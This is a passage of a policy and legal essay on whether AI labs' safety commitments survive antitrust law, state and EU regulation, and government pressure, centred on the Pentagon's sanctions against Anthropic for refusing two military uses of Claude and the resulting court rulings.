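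A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A court might be more willing to allow a shared testing standard than a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI, because antitrust law has long allowed technical standards that leave companies free to compete.

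Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support exempting such powerful companies, and Trump rejected calls for regulation. The lawsuit makes it riskier for the labs to stop together, which matters because Anthropic says it cannot promise to stop alone. Even a suit that fails can discourage cooperation, because a company facing an antitrust case risks having to pay three times the damage if it loses.

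Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a proposal for outside testing of frontier models by the summer of 2026. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day. Hassabis prefers a body that the industry funds and the government oversees, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. Critics suspect that the large labs want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. That is a fair worry about the details of any such law, but leaders who expect competition to make them break their own promises would also have an honest reason to ask for one.

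### Laws that hold a lab to its framework

Three laws already make some voluntary commitments legally binding, regardless of who runs the company. GovAI notes that all three laws build on the labs' own frameworks.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty | Whether a lab may rewrite its framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
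| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes, on broadly similar terms |
| European Union's AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the duty to reduce serious risks remains |

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also protects employees who report certain dangers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. A $1 million fine would be minor for a leading lab, since Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The publicity and the legal finding would probably matter more.

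The labs can also choose which promises to put in legally enforceable documents. Anthropic's policy states that the company handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents, and OpenAI does the same with its Frontier Governance Framework. The more ambitious promises are therefore mostly in documents that California cannot directly enforce. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a lab could still violate the law by secretly ignoring its voluntary policy, but not by openly abandoning it.

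A safety commitment may be too vague to enforce even when the law requires a company to keep it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A law that makes companies follow their own rules also gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to comply with.

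New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act will create an office to oversee developers and give them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Justice Department could also challenge both states' laws in court under a December 2025 executive order that directs it to contest state AI laws.

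The European Union's rules are harder for a company to escape by rewriting its own safety framework. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks whatever their frameworks contain, and companies that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice have agreed to proceed only if they judge those risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but the European Commission can dispute their conclusion, fine a company and, in a serious case, require it to restrict or withdraw a model. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic's largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. A lab could avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, but it would leave those customers to its competitors.

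## Whether commitments survive government coercion

European regulators can make a lab keep its safety promises, but a government can also penalise it for keeping them. The US Department of Defense penalised Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to let it use Claude models for two purposes. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models from sale.

### What a government can do to a lab

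| Lever | What the government can do | Main legal limit | What a board, trust or charter adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement | Stop buying, or demand new terms | Contracting rules and the First Amendment | Directors can turn down the money with little fear of shareholder lawsuits |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclude a company from military systems and from contractors' work on them | Two statutes, each with its own definition of risk | No defence |
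| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get access to a technology | Mainly the Constitution | No defence |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Unclear whether it covers terms the company has never offered | No defence |
| Informal pressure | Ask, criticise or threaten | The First Amendment, if officials use threats to suppress speech | Directors and trustees can support a leader who refuses |

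A charter mainly governs the relationship between directors and stockholders. It cannot override federal law, and directors who knowingly make their company break the law breach their duty of loyalty to it. So a mission guardian can help a lab refuse a government request but not a valid order.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and nobody has tested how far it applies to AI. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply an unrestricted Claude. But its limits on military use were only contract terms, so the government could have answered that it wanted the same model without those terms.

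### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for these customers to allow, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it could not see how the military used Claude or block prohibited uses.

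In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

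The two sides exchanged draft contracts for three months. On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The two sides also quarrelled over the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about Claude's role. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

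Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

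### The sanctions

President Trump announced the punishment on social media about an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it, even activity unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

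The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The department could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The sanctions made refusing much more expensive for Anthropic and served as a warning to other suppliers that might refuse.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law.

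| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | The same, or "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
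| Position now | Blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on March 26. In her final ruling in August, she found that officials had sanctioned Anthropic in retaliation for its public criticism of them, without first giving it a hearing. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, because it could not reach or alter Claude once the model was running on military systems. The ruling covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott as well as the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

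The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war.

In September the majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the military would need new versions. The majority also saw no retaliation, because in its view the department had excluded Anthropic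 for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, similarly complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

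Legal commentators have mostly taken Anthropic's side. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements described a narrower threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of mid-November, the court had not decided whether to do so.

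*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the department can, for now, remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. It cannot enforce the wider boycott. Neither court gave Anthropic a right to keep both its two limits and its military business. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers but objected to the further punishment it imposed.

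### What the other labs signed

OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI for classified military work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to the parts of the text it published, the department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and ran the models on its own cloud service, with cleared staff involved.

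xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, as Axios reported in February. It has not published its terms. Google, which had dropped its pledge against weapons work a year earlier, signed a classified agreement in April. The Information reported that the agreement allows any lawful government purpose. It also reportedly says that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

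OpenAI and Google mentioned the same two dangers as Anthropic. The main difference is over who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted to ban some uses that the law allows, while OpenAI's clause on weapons largely repeats limits the government already places on itself. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." That was harsh, since OpenAI controls its own filters and could use them to block some uses in practice, which Anthropic's contractual ban could not do. But that control also exposes OpenAI to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because a company that can change a model's filters can deny the military some of the model's functions.

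### Was it conviction?

Goldblatt attributes the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI to leadership conviction. Amodei refused despite a specific and credible threat, and did not give way when Trump carried it out. But several other differences between the companies could have produced the contrast.

Anthropic was defending terms it already had, while OpenAI was negotiating for new work. If Anthropic had given up the two limits, it would have been retreating publicly under threat. OpenAI could sign and still say it had kept its principles, so its leaders may have believed they were giving up less than Amodei would have.

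Anthropic's funding made its refusal easier to survive but does not explain why it refused. The company had just raised $30 billion, 150 times the maximum value of the military agreement. But the threatened sanctions put far more revenue at risk than the agreement was worth, and OpenAI and Google could also have afforded to lose a contract of that size.

Employees at rival labs shared Anthropic's concerns. Clearinghouse's list of court records includes a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities. Their employers signed anyway, so having sympathetic staff was not enough to make a lab refuse. Staff pressure may still have been stronger at Anthropic, whose mission-minded employees might have left if it had given in.

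Some customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, and the government later argued in court that the company's valuation had increased. But Amodei could not have counted on this beforehand, and many business customers were frightened.

Politics may explain why the government treated the labs differently. Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife later gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fund. Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for favouring regulation. If politics is the explanation, Anthropic might have had trouble getting OpenAI's terms, and the contrast between the labs reflects the government's choices as well as their own.

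Amodei's convictions also did not protect every promise, since Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in the same week that it refused Hegseth. Amodei evidently cared more about the two military limits or thought them more worth the cost. Goldblatt's explanation is therefore most convincing as a claim about those limits. Conviction probably did matter there, because a less determined leader would have had strong financial reasons to accept a compromise like OpenAI's. But two companies are too few to tell how much it mattered.

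### The trust, the founders and the board

In February, Anthropic's co-founders did not yet hold the founder share, and directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not yet make up a majority of the board. The trust's directors would therefore have needed another director's support to force Amodei to refuse.

There is no public record of whether or how Anthropic's directors voted, but they at least let the refusal stand and authorised two expensive lawsuits against the government. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation made this easier to defend to stockholders, and the company told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

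Leading an independent company probably mattered more than holding any special voting right. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, could not have refused on Google's behalf, whatever he believed. Amodei could refuse because he led the whole company and his board did not stop him. Musk's voting control would have given him the same freedom at SpaceX, but he accepted the government's terms. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its foundation's safety committee reviewed the military contract.

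### When the government wanted more caution

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking labs to give the government access to their best models for up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

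Export controls can cover foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and knowingly violating the controls is a crime. A lab that cannot check every user's nationality may therefore have to withdraw a model from everyone. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which Judge Lin had found the section 3252 designation arbitrary. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it would have to show something like retaliation.

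Anthropic complied with the government's order in June. Comparing this with February is useful because Anthropic had the same chief executive, Amodei, both times. In February the government was a customer whose terms Anthropic could lawfully reject, and in June it was a regulator. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei favours a federal agency that can block releases and may have minded this order less. But even a leader who hated the order would have had to comply or risk prosecution.

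The June order restricted the use of AI, whereas Hegseth had demanded fewer restrictions. A government can therefore impose caution that no board has asked for. It can also impose it on every lab at once, so a careful lab need not fear losing business to a careless one. But a government can change its policy quickly. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell which dangers would lead it to hold back a model, or whether it treats all labs alike.

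### Who should decide on military use

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues on democratic grounds that voters can hold a president responsible for how the country fights but cannot remove the head of an AI company. Amodei himself has acknowledged that nobody elected him. In AFPI's view, a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

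Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes the majority's practical fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. A commander could hardly depend on that in battle. Lawfare criticized the sanctions but also accepted that the government had some reason to worry about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier.

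Anthropic replies that refusing to sell something is not a veto. At the appeal hearing in May, its lawyer said the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department had also accepted the limits in a contract, so Anthropic did not impose them after the military had come to depend on Claude.

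A use can be lawful without the approval of voters or Congress, perhaps only because Congress has not yet considered it. A company that knows its model makes mistakes may also have better information than the official who wants to use the model. The government has no duty to follow the company's warning, but it could listen and choose another supplier without punishing the company for speaking up.

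A department spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* also denied any interest in the forbidden uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military and given the public little protection. In that case, the dispute was mainly about who would decide what was allowed if the department's plans changed.

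I think AFPI is right that the military should not obey a company's views about war, and the democratic argument for this is strong. But it is a much weaker defence of the sanctions. The president and the defence secretary are only part of an elected government, and Judge Lin and Judge Henderson thought the two officials had exceeded statutes that Congress wrote.

### Courts, statutes and joint action

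Courts protected Anthropic in a way its charter could not. Judge Lin suspended the sanctions 27 days after Trump announced them, before they could do most of the damage the company feared. A court's help also affects what the next lab will do, because it lowers the expected cost of refusing. Suppose that a lab would lose a contract worth *c*, that the government would impose further sanctions costing *L* with probability *q*, and that a court would block them in time with probability *r*. The expected cost of refusing is

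*c* + *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

In a hypothetical example, the contract is worth $0.1 billion, the sanctions would cost $4 billion, and there is a 50% chance that the government imposes them. Refusing costs $2.1 billion on average if courts never block the sanctions, and $0.6 billion if they block them three times out of four. More leaders would be willing to refuse at the lower cost, including some with weaker convictions than Amodei's.

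Anthropic won in San Francisco partly because officials had attacked it openly. A more careful administration could let a contract lapse, give a dry explanation and leave a judge little evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes refusal riskier for every military supplier unless the full court overturns it. A lab with less cash than Anthropic might give in before any judge could rule.

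A statute could protect the commitment more reliably by binding the government instead of the lab. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and the ban would apply to every lab's models regardless of who ran the lab. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite, but Congress could turn them into law. Congress could also specify that a supply-chain risk requires malicious intent, as Judge Henderson thought existing law already did. But a later Congress could repeal these protections, or pass a law compelling labs to serve the military on its terms.

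Joint action would address the weakness that Hegseth used in February, when he told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. If every leading lab had insisted on the same two limits, the department could not have escaped them by replacing Anthropic with another leading lab. But a single lab willing to sell without the limits is enough to undo a common position, and SpaceXAI had already accepted the department's standard.

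An agreement among labs to refuse would also be legally dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held illegal a boycott by lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until the local government raised their fees. Labs could answer that they were not seeking more money, and courts have protected some political boycotts. But the labs would still be competitors jointly dictating terms to a customer.

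Supporting one another in court is much safer. Trade associations and retired military officers also filed briefs for Anthropic, and *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth's Designation of Anthropic* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, credited tech companies and their employees with speaking out against the sanctions. This support does not stop a rival from taking the contract. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for certain voluntary agreements that serve national defence, but only if the administration approves them. It would be unlikely to approve an agreement to refuse its own terms.
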